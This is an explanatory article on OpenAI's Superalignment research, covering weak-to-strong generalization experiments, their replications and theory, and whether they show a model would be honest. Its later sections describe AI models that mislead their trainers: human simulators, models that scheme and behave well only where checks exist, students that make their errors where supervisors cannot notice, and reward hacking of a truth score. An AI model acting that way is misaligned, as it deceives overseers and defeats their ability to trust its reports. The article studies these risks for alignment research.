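# Weak-to-strong generalization and honesty in OpenAI's Superalignment research

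## What was the Superalignment team's plan, and why did it need models to be honest about what people cannot check?

Superalignment was an OpenAI research team that worked from July 2023 to May 2024 on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In December 2023 the team published its best-known idea, weak-to-strong generalization, which is that a capable model (the strong student) trained on the answers of a less capable party (the weak supervisor) may outperform that supervisor. The team used small models as supervisors in its experiments but intended humans to fill that role eventually. It hoped that a model trained on people's imperfect answers would tell them the truth about things they could not check.

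That hope depends on three claims: that a student can be more accurate than its teacher, that trainers can draw out what a model knows, and that a model will say what it believes. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### Approval and truth

In 2023 developers mostly aligned language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. People compare its answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgement is the method's only check on correctness, so the training signal is reliable only when raters can tell which answers are correct.

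*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which reported the team's experiments, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A rater could ask the assistant, which presumably has some grasp of what it wrote, but could not judge its answer either, so the assistant may well earn as much reward for a false reassurance as for a true warning.

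In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2023), Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and one of the team's two leaders, distinguished between two rules a system might learn from RLHF. Its trainers want it to avoid anything it knows to be a mistake, but RLHF trains it to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, and it might learn only that. Both rules produce the same behaviour wherever the raters are competent, so the ratings can't show which one the system has learned.

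A model is honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true, whatever it believes. Burns and colleagues take this distinction from *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021), which defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A model that mistakenly believes a piece of code is safe, and says so, is honest but not truthful. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever the model internally treats as true, and researchers cannot always find out what that is. When they cannot, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

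The 2023 paper does not apply its own distinction consistently. A footnote defines honesty as reporting beliefs, but an appendix listing abilities worth drawing out of a strong model describes honesty as judging whether a given statement is true or false. The appendix's definition tests accuracy, and a model could judge statements correctly but still say something else when it had a reason to.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predicting model has the information that the footage is fake. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts when its trainers cannot check them.

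*ELK prize results*, from their institute, the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a guarded diamond. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may have taken it and hacked the camera to show it still in place. The trainers want a model that answers from its own knowledge, and so reports the theft. They may instead get a human simulator, a model that has learned to say what a human would say. Since a person watching the screen would see the same picture in both cases, the human simulator gives the same answer in both.

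More careful labelling does not remove the problem. As Scott Alexander explains in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, even if the trainers make no mistakes in their example answers, "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" fit those answers equally well. If the trainers make mistakes, the second rule fits better.

### An AI system to do the research

Leike planned to have AI do most of the work of aligning systems beyond human judgement. He had described the idea by March 2022 in a post titled *An MVP for alignment* (an MVP, or "minimum viable product", is the simplest version worth releasing). He saw a danger in the plan from the start, and *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique, quotes his warning that a closely related system might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

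The idea became company strategy in August 2022 with OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They proposed to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. Nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working at every level of capability, and they thought one would be very hard to find, but a system that did alignment research faster and better than people might find it. Such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so they expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, published in December 2022, Leike called this "a more modest goal" than solving every alignment problem and listed it among his five reasons for optimism.

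At this stage Leike did not want to rely on generalization at all. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he told Daniel Filan that he originally thought of keeping the tasks people checked similar to the ones they didn't, so that good behaviour on the first would predict good behaviour on the second. Neural networks generalize less well when the tasks differ, and nobody understands why they generalize as they do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, kept asking what would happen if someone did, and a small group around Collin Burns began to study the question.

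When Leike and Sutskever announced the new team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) on 5 July 2023, generalization was already one of its research areas. The announcement set a goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and a four-year deadline for solving the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also pledged 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date. Leike told Filan that "secured" covered everything the company could already use plus everything it had on order, and he told Wiblin that the pledge was to the problem, not necessarily to this one team. According to Fortune (2024), the team never got anything close to that amount.

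Burns and colleagues restate the plan in an appendix to the 2023 paper, in four steps:

1. Once a model is capable enough to automate machine-learning research, and alignment research in particular, make it the goal to align that model well enough to do the work safely and productively.
2. Align it with the most scalable techniques available. The candidates include RLHF, AI-assisted human evaluation and weak-to-strong training.
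3. Check the result with the best evaluation tools, such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour and inspection of the model's internals.
4. Spend a large amount of computing power on having the model work out how to align vastly smarter systems, and repeat from there.

Weak-to-strong training was meant for step 2. According to the paper, the first model that can automate this research will probably already be superhuman in some important respects, so RLHF alone probably won't be enough.

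The plan needed the model to be honest because the team would have the model do more research than people could read. Leike told Filan that the first thing to settle was whether the system would lie. A clever system could present its results so that anyone who acted on them gave it more power. One safeguard he described was to train a separate model to answer truthfully "according to the model's best knowledge", and then ask it whether code from the first model contained a hidden flaw. This safeguard would use weak-to-strong training in step 3 as well, and it would be only as reliable as the second model's answers.

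### Teaching the concept of truth

Leike set out the proposal about honesty in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), an essay that accompanied the paper. Suppose people want a large model to tell them the truth about hard questions they cannot answer. They collect questions they can answer and label those as well as they can. Their labels will contain errors, perhaps more than the model would make by itself. They then train the model to extend the concept "truth" from these questions to the hard ones.

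Burns and colleagues hope a large pretrained model can learn from flawed labels because it already has the relevant knowledge. If it can write complicated code, it should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. It then doesn't need to learn a new skill from the labels. They only have to indicate which of the things it already represents its trainers want it to report, and somewhat inaccurate labels might be enough for that. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that, naively, the training rewards the model for imitating its supervisor, errors included, which is a reason to expect the approach to fail.

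Leike sketched a calculation for Filan that shows how little labelling this might take. Suppose, contrary to how networks really work, that one neuron among *N* registers whether a piece of code is bad. Each correct label rules out about half of the remaining neurons, so finding the right one takes about log₂ *N* labels, or about 30 for a billion neurons.

The same calculation shows a weakness in the proposal. Suppose a second neuron registers what a human rater would think of the code. It matches the labels just as well wherever the raters were right, and better wherever they were wrong. No number of labels will steer the training towards the first neuron unless something else favours it. Burns and colleagues list among their plan's assumptions that a concept such as honesty is natural enough to a superhuman model for trainers to elicit it, and that base models are not already deceptive.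 They do not call either assumption safe by default. Five months before the paper came out, Leike told Filan that the technique would extract a model's true best beliefs if it worked, but that "we haven't actually proven this out".

Scalable oversight, the team's other main line of work, tries to improve the supervision. For example, a second model points to a suspected bug, and the human judge only has to confirm it, which is much easier than finding it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that written critiques from a model raised the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average. Weak-to-strong training instead takes the supervision as it is and tries to improve what the student learns from it. Leike thought either approach could be enough on its own if it worked perfectly, but he expected to combine them by having people label data with AI help and then training the strongest available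 model on those labels to act as a reward model. He was least comfortable with relying on generalization alone, which he called a "leap of faith".

### How large a gap?

The essay also estimates how far beyond human level these methods would have to work, measured by the computing power used for pretraining. Leike estimates that the first automated alignment researcher would use less than 10,000 times as much as a human-level model (4 orders of magnitude), and superintelligence more than 10 billion times as much (10 orders of magnitude). The team's methods had to cover only the smaller gap, and the automated researcher would have to develop methods for the rest.

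He thinks simple weak-to-strong training might supply 1 of the 4 orders of magnitude. People can judge better work than they can produce, which should supply at least 1 or 2 more, and scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining 1 or 2. Only the second estimate is supported by data. In earlier work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had found a gap of about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude between the quality of answers its contractors could write and the quality they could evaluate.

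Leike calls the 4 "a rough educated guess" and explains why it may be too low. Models' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. GPT-4, for example, was better than anyone at trivia but worse than most educated people at arithmetic. A model that matches alignment researchers even at the task that is hardest to automate will probably be far ahead of them at many others, so it may be well beyond the range in which the methods work.

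### Is the plan circular?

Many critics objected that an AI system must already be aligned before people can trust it with alignment research, and aligning it looks like the problem it was supposed to solve. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) welcomed the money and the candour but argued that a human-level alignment researcher would be a general intelligence, and asked why OpenAI thought it could align one. He also expected errors to accumulate, as in a game of telephone, if each system aligned its successor. Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, summed up the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". OpenAI had conceded much of this in August 2022, when it wrote that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

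Filan asked Leike what would be left for the automated researcher to solve once people had solved everything needed to build it. Leike answered that aligning the first automated researcher is a smaller problem than aligning a superintelligence. The first system would do small, well-defined tasks that human researchers understand, and it would begin by aligning a slightly better successor. Aligning a superintelligence would take methods that nobody could yet describe.

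That answer still requires people to trust the first system's work. Here Leike relied on the principle that evaluating research is easier than producing it, which appears in all his writing on the plan. A reader can recognise a good idea in a paper even if they could not have thought of it. Leike gave weak-to-strong generalization as an example. He wrote that he probably would not have come up with it, but the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing when Burns proposed it.

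Mowshowitz was not persuaded. Leike had cited peer review, where reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. When two reviewers disagree, one must be wrong, so more than a tenth of the verdicts are mistaken even on that yes-or-no question. Mowshowitz's better point is that if evaluation is easy for 99 tasks in 100, a deceptive system will do its damage in the hundredth, so a good average offers no protection. In the discussion under his link post for the December 2022 essay, Leike conceded that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy, and said he was not sure that it is always easier than generation. One commenter there accepted the principle for a system's behaviour but not for its motives, and noted that a system with bad motives might choose its outputs to fool the evaluator.

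The principle therefore answers the objection that the plan is circular only for research that people can judge. Beyond that limit, they have to take the system's word, so the plan depends on the system being honest. Leike has not since claimed that the limit has been overcome. By January 2026 he was working at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight" and that people would be able to read and understand its work. But he also classed alignment research among the "hard fuzzy tasks", and reported that oversight research had made little progress on those despite much of a year's effort.

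## How far did strong models surpass their weak teachers in the 2023 experiments?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested the claim that a student can be more accurate than its teacher, which is the easiest of the plan's three claims to test. They had no broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They chose tasks with answers that people could check so that they could score the student. The results cover models of that year, and the largest they used was GPT-4.

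### The design

For a typical language task, Burns and colleagues split the dataset in half. They finetuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels (finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task). The weak supervisor then labelled the second half, making some mistakes, and they finetuned a large model, the strong student, on those labels. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. They call its score on held-out test questions the strong ceiling and treat it as a measure of the large model's full ability on the task.

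The main experiments used only base models that shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not included, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is one of the small models in this set, with roughly GPT-2's ability.

The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

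A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1. In the paper's image test, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the students were two versions of DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. Burns and colleagues left DINO unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested the result on 10,000 others.

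| DINO version | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 (more accurate) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 (less accurate) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42. The ResNet-50 student has a higher PGR despite being less accurate, because its ceiling is much lower. PGR measures how much of a model's own ability the weak labels brought out, so it can't be used to rank different students by accuracy.

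The image test also addresses a concern about the language experiments. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included questions much like the test questions, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to bring out. DINO was pretrained without any labelled images, and the students built on it still beat AlexNet.

Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers during development, which risks tuning a method to the test. To limit this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

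### Plain training on weak labels

The simplest method is to finetune the student on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried this in three settings, and the student nearly always beat its supervisor, though the margin varied widely.

The strong models did best on 22 standard language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%. For example, the model sees a science question with a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues gave typical scores for models trained on correct labels: about 62% for a GPT-2-level model and about 90% for GPT-4. The student's task is to recover as much of that 28-point gap as possible, and the share it recovers is called the performance gap recovered (PGR). PGR was above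 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging for a plan that has to work when the supervisor is much weaker than the student.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for its main example, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model. The introduction puts the performance gap recovered (PGR) at about half, but the results section reports a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, which seems to be the same pair.

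In the chess setting, the model had to write out the best move in a puzzle position. PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor, larger students had lower PGR. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors even made some students worse than the same model with no finetuning on puzzles. PGR doesn't show this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with what the student could do before. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar effect on some of its tasks, where students that were already more accurate than their supervisors became less accurate after training on the supervisors' labels.

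The third setting, reward modeling, is the closest to how developers align models. The student sees two candidate replies to a ChatGPT user and predicts which one human raters preferred. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the raters' preference, though the raters may have been wrong about the facts. Plain training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues said in the talk that they did not really understand why the results were so much worse in this setting than in the others.

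### Letting the student disagree

On the language tasks, the most effective way to reduce the student's copying of its supervisor's errors was to change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Burns and colleagues call this change an auxiliary confidence loss.

Weak labels on these tasks are probabilities. A label of 0.3 means that the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance. In plain training, the weak label is the target that the student's prediction should match. The confidence loss replaces it with a mixture:

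target = (1 − *a*) × weak label + *a* × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Over the first fifth of training, the weight *a* rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. If the weak label is 0.3, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and *a* is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target pulls the student towards "yes", whereas training on the weak label alone would have pulled it towards "no".

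Under this formula, once *a* is above 0.5, the target always favors the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is in the opposite one. The weak labels can still make the target less extreme, but they can't reverse it. The student therefore has to learn the right task from the weak labels early in training, because after that the loss mostly strengthens whatever rule the student has learned, which helps only if the rule is a good one.

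Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer, so they set the rounding cut-off to make exactly half of the predictions in each batch round to 1. This made little difference for most datasets but helped a lot in a few. With unbalanced data, researchers would have to estimate the proportion from the weak labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When Burns and colleagues announced the work, they put the resulting model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was only at GPT-2's level. On some datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training. The loss also hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, which tended to be ones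 where larger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels. The loss did not help with reward modeling.

Many other remedies did little or nothing. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training labels too closely, but none helped significantly. Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

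### Smaller steps and better preparation

OpenAI's plan called for each aligned system to help align a slightly better one, and Zvi Mowshowitz had objected that errors would build up along the chain. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this plan called bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on. They used two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student.

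In chess, accuracy levelled off as the student grew under plain training, but kept rising when bootstrapping added intermediate models. Bootstrapping brought small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this pattern unsurprising, since chess was the only setting where PGR had fallen as the gap widened, and so the only one where several small steps should beat one big one. The chess result is some evidence against Mowshowitz's objection, but it covers only three steps on puzzles with a single best answer. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

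Generative finetuning did help in reward modeling. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without showing it which replies the raters had preferred. They expected this to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, and so easier for weak labels to pick out. It raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had received the same finetuning. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the text itself may have given the student some outside help.

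Reward modeling still had the weakest results, and these are the main basis for the paper's conclusion that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". In the talk, Burns and colleagues said more bluntly that RLHF "probably won't scale". The evidence is indirect because they measured only the accuracy of reward models and never used one to train another model, which is the second half of RLHF. Their supervisors were also small language models, whose mistakes may differ from people's. A much higher PGR later proved possible on a chat-preference task, where AI agents working for Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reached 0.97 in 2026, compared with 0.23 for hand-tuned earlier methods.

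### Copying the supervisor's errors

With unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to fit the weak labels perfectly and reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, for a PGR of zero. The student can outperform its supervisor only if it fits the labels imperfectly, in a way that happens to leave out the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising individual examples. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling and, compared with training to the end, about 15 points on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires the correct answers,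 so Burns and colleagues call it cheating and do not count it as a method. The confidence loss gave some of the same benefit without correct answers.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduced the pattern in a small controlled experiment. When trained on 75 weakly labelled examples, the student fitted all of them and did about as well as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000 examples, it did better than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early in training and then got worse.

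Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer, and found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did. The team had not expected this, since a larger model can fit its training labels more closely and so should copy more of the supervisor's mistakes. They suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when data are limited, but they do not claim to fully understand the effect.

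The OpenAI researchers also found that the kind of error matters as much as the number. In one test on science questions, they compared sets of weak labels that were equally accurate. When the wrong labels were random, the student did much better than the labels it had learned from. The student hardly improved on its supervisor when the supervisor used only some of the student's own internal features, because the student could then reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. In a more extreme test, where the question included the supervisor's answer, almost all of the gain disappeared. The main results therefore depend partly on small models making mistakes that large models do not easily imitate.

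A student that repeats some of its supervisor's errors may still contain better information than its answers show. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to a student trained on weak labels. Averaged over several language tasks, the probe was 78% accurate, noticeably better than the student's own answers. The same kind of probe on the original base model reached 72%, and full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answer easier to read from inside the model, even where the model did not give it. This result is relevant to the claim that trainers can draw out information a model already contains, but the probe needed correct labels, which people would lack in the intended use.

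### A replication on open models

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on the GPT-4 family because OpenAI had not released those models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the language experiments on models that anyone can download. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which is about 16 times as large, as the student. The researchers used the original language datasets and a few additions, 25 in all. Every model was nearly perfect on four of them, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

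That result confirms the basic effect on models from different developers, although only for language tasks. Attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. In one, the researchers used the trained student to relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In others, they trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activity and used them to answer the questions directly, filter out suspicious labels or replace the labels. These usually did worse than plain training. Two alternative loss functions were not convincingly better either.

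The confidence loss came closest to working. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average advantage was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one statistical test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the 2023 result. OpenAI's graphs also show little benefit from the confidence loss at the point where EleutherAI estimated its two models would fall. The large improvement appeared only with much bigger gaps between teacher and student, which EleutherAI did not test.

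EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. In other work, students trained on weak labels have still performed worse than models trained on correct ones, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes this gap as persistent across several later studies. The replication's results also varied considerably with the task and the size of the models, so a method that works in one setting may fail in another. EleutherAI therefore argues that people supervising a superhuman model would have to verify that it had generalized as they wanted, using a source of correct answers more reliable than their own labels.

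## Do those results show that a model would be honest where nobody can check?

They do not. Burns and colleagues showed that a student can be more accurate than its teacher on questions whose answers the researchers already had. The linear probe result comes closest to a test of honesty, and it is discouraging because it suggests that a student may hold information it does not report.

### From judging statements to making them

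Burns and colleagues suggest two ways to use a truth classifier, a model that can judge whether statements are true. Developers could turn it into a reward model and train an assistant to say things the classifier scores as true. Or people could keep it as an "oracle" and question it themselves. The assistant would be only as reliable as the scores it was trained on. With an oracle, people wouldn't need to trust an assistant, but they would still have to trust the classifier's answers to questions they cannot check.

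Either use requires the classifier to work on harder questions than the ones people labelled. The main experiments did not test this, because the small supervisors labelled easy and hard questions alike. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy examples only, with correct labels. For chess, they used puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300 on the Elo scale, which measures difficulty for human players. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on those rated 2000 or more they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally helped. So a model may fail to extend a skill to harder cases even when all its training labels are correct.

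### Learning to predict the supervisor

Human labels will contain mistakes, and future models will probably be very good at predicting those mistakes, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Such a model could become a human simulator, giving the answer a human would give even when it knows that answer is wrong. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small language models that supervised them, so Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic.

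In one test, the researchers made imitation easy by writing the supervisor's answer into each question. With plain training, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

If a student can predict the supervisor's mistakes, more data can teach it to copy them. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 80% of the labels are right in any large group of similar statements. The truth is then the best rule the student can find, and more data makes this clearer. But if the supervisor is wrong about every statement on certain subjects, "say what the supervisor would say" fits all the labels, while "say what is true" fits only 80%, so more data favours the wrong rule.

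Burns and colleagues held the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. When they put the wrong labels on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept rising throughout training. People's mistakes about hard questions are unlikely to be random, because people share misconceptions.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that makes the point more precise:

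student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

All three quantities are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 1.0 and the disagreement is 0.4, the student's error is at most 0.6. The theorem assumes that:

- the task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error;
- the student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set;
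- the true function is in that set;
- the student finds the function in the set that best fits the teacher's labels.

The proof is geometric. The student ends up at the point in the set closest to the teacher. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

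Charikar and colleagues also proved a version that allows for limited data and for a true function slightly outside the set. In their experiments on synthetic data and on molecular properties such as solubility, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. The convexity assumption holds when researchers train only a network's last layer, but generally not when they finetune the whole network, as Burns and colleagues did in their main experiments. The theorem also doesn't cover classification, and most of the 2023 tasks were classification tasks. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, using a different measure of disagreement.

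For honesty, the worrying case is when the student and supervisor don't disagree at all. If the functions the student can learn include "what the supervisor would say", that one fits the labels perfectly, so the student adopts it and gains nothing. This could happen with any model that can represent human judgement closely, so the theorem does not guarantee that such a model will improve on its human teachers. Disagreement is not good in itself, either. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the student had the poorer grasp of the data, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

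Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained less when their errors resembled their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more similar to each other's. Both findings are correlations, but they count against a plan in which each AI system helps to align the next.

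The best evidence on the other side comes from the 2023 paper, in which larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. That trend held over a wide range of sizes, but the supervisors were small language models. It may not hold for human errors, which models see throughout their training data. Another approach is to remove the mistakes before the student sees them. The method in *Trust Functions* uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. Students trained this way were nearly as accurate on general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles as they would have been with correct labels. Researchers can't read a human teacher's internal activity in this way, so people would need another way to tell which of their own judgements to trust.

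### What the models had already read

GPT-4 had probably read questions much like those in the tests, but a superhuman model's most important knowledge might appear in no human text. Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit. By contrast, much of the knowledge they tested was already easy to elicit, since on many of their seven language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples in a prompt worked about as well as finetuning them.

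The best reply is the image test with AlexNet and DINO, which shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model learned without being given the answers. But people can easily recognise the objects in photographs, so the test does not show whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that no person has.

Two papers from May 2026 examine what pretraining contributes. In one, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. They prove that a student starting from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, and ends up worse than the weak supervisor. A student that pretraining has already pointed in roughly the right direction can surpass the supervisor, but the supervisor's bias limits how far it can improve. They also tested hundreds of snapshots saved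 during the pretraining of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. They acknowledge that other theoretical work has found gains without pretraining in special settings.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study small two-layer networks. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for the right feature to a small region of the space, but has not identified the feature. They prove that the student can find it with help from a teacher that is already nearly right. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that region, not the whole space, and the student keeps its other skills, which ordinary finetuning can destroy. However, the proof only guarantees that the student's error falls to roughly the teacher's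 level, so it does not show that the student surpasses its teacher on the task.

Both papers support the idea that weak labels draw out a model's knowledge instead of supplying it, so the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Neither paper shows whether pretraining gives a model a usable concept of truth for questions that people have never been able to answer.

### A student that misleads

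Instead of learning the wrong rule, the student might know what its trainers want and withhold it. Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone. They plan to draw out the knowledge of this "capable but safe" model before anyone turns it into an agent.

Soon after the paper appeared, Ansh Radhakrishnan, with help from three colleagues, published a post on the forum LessWrong that distinguishes models that are scheming, meaning that they are trying to defeat their trainers' tests, from models that are not. If a model is not scheming, researchers can measure a method as Burns and colleagues did, by withholding the correct answers and seeing how well the student does. If it is scheming, a good score on questions that people can check may mean only that the model detected that they could. Radhakrishnan thought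 it was unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on a scheming model, though he did not consider this problem fatal. A commenter expected every weak-to-strong method to fail a test in which an adversary controls how the model misbehaves.

Radhakrishnan suggests training models on subjects that are as hard as alignment research but easier to check, possibly including cryptography. The model would then have to carry its good behaviour over to a new subject but not to a harder one, which he thinks would probably be easier. He points out that this does not solve the problem of scheming, because a model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only in the one people check.

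Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for something like this in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. A weak model learned to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones from 4,000 correctly labelled examples, then labelled 4,000 more to teach a strong model the same preference. In some runs, the researchers added a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding the strong model for leaning towards harmful replies or by also training it on examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

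The researchers then looked at the test questions that the student got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that fell on questions the strong model knew and the weak model didn't. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer at least 75% confidence. When the students were reward models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest teacher. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student grew. Placing an intermediate model between the two lowered the scores somewhat, but using only the teacher's correct, confident labels did not help.

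"Deception" is a strong word for this. Some new mistakes would fall in that category even if they were spread at random, so a score above zero is weak evidence of deception. Yang and colleagues reply that, in the runs they compared, the score grew faster than the category did, and they conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that where the teacher is unsure, its labels are close to 50% and influence the student only weakly, so a conflicting goal can override those labels before it overrides others. This can happen even if the student has no idea what its teacher knows. Yang and colleagues also found a similar pattern with no conflicting goal, but they concede that wrong labels could have caused it.

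The result is worrying even without any intent to deceive. Commercial models have to meet several goals at once, and if those goals conflict, the damage may occur mostly where the supervisor is least able to notice it.

### Training against a truth score

If developers use a truth classifier as a reward model, the assistant learns to do whatever scores highly, including exploiting the classifier's mistakes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), when such training goes too far, the score usually keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls and then falls. So a classifier that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be a bad training target. Burns and colleagues assume either that the concepts they elicit will withstand this training or that aligning a model will require only a little of it. Their experiments stopped before either assumption could fail.

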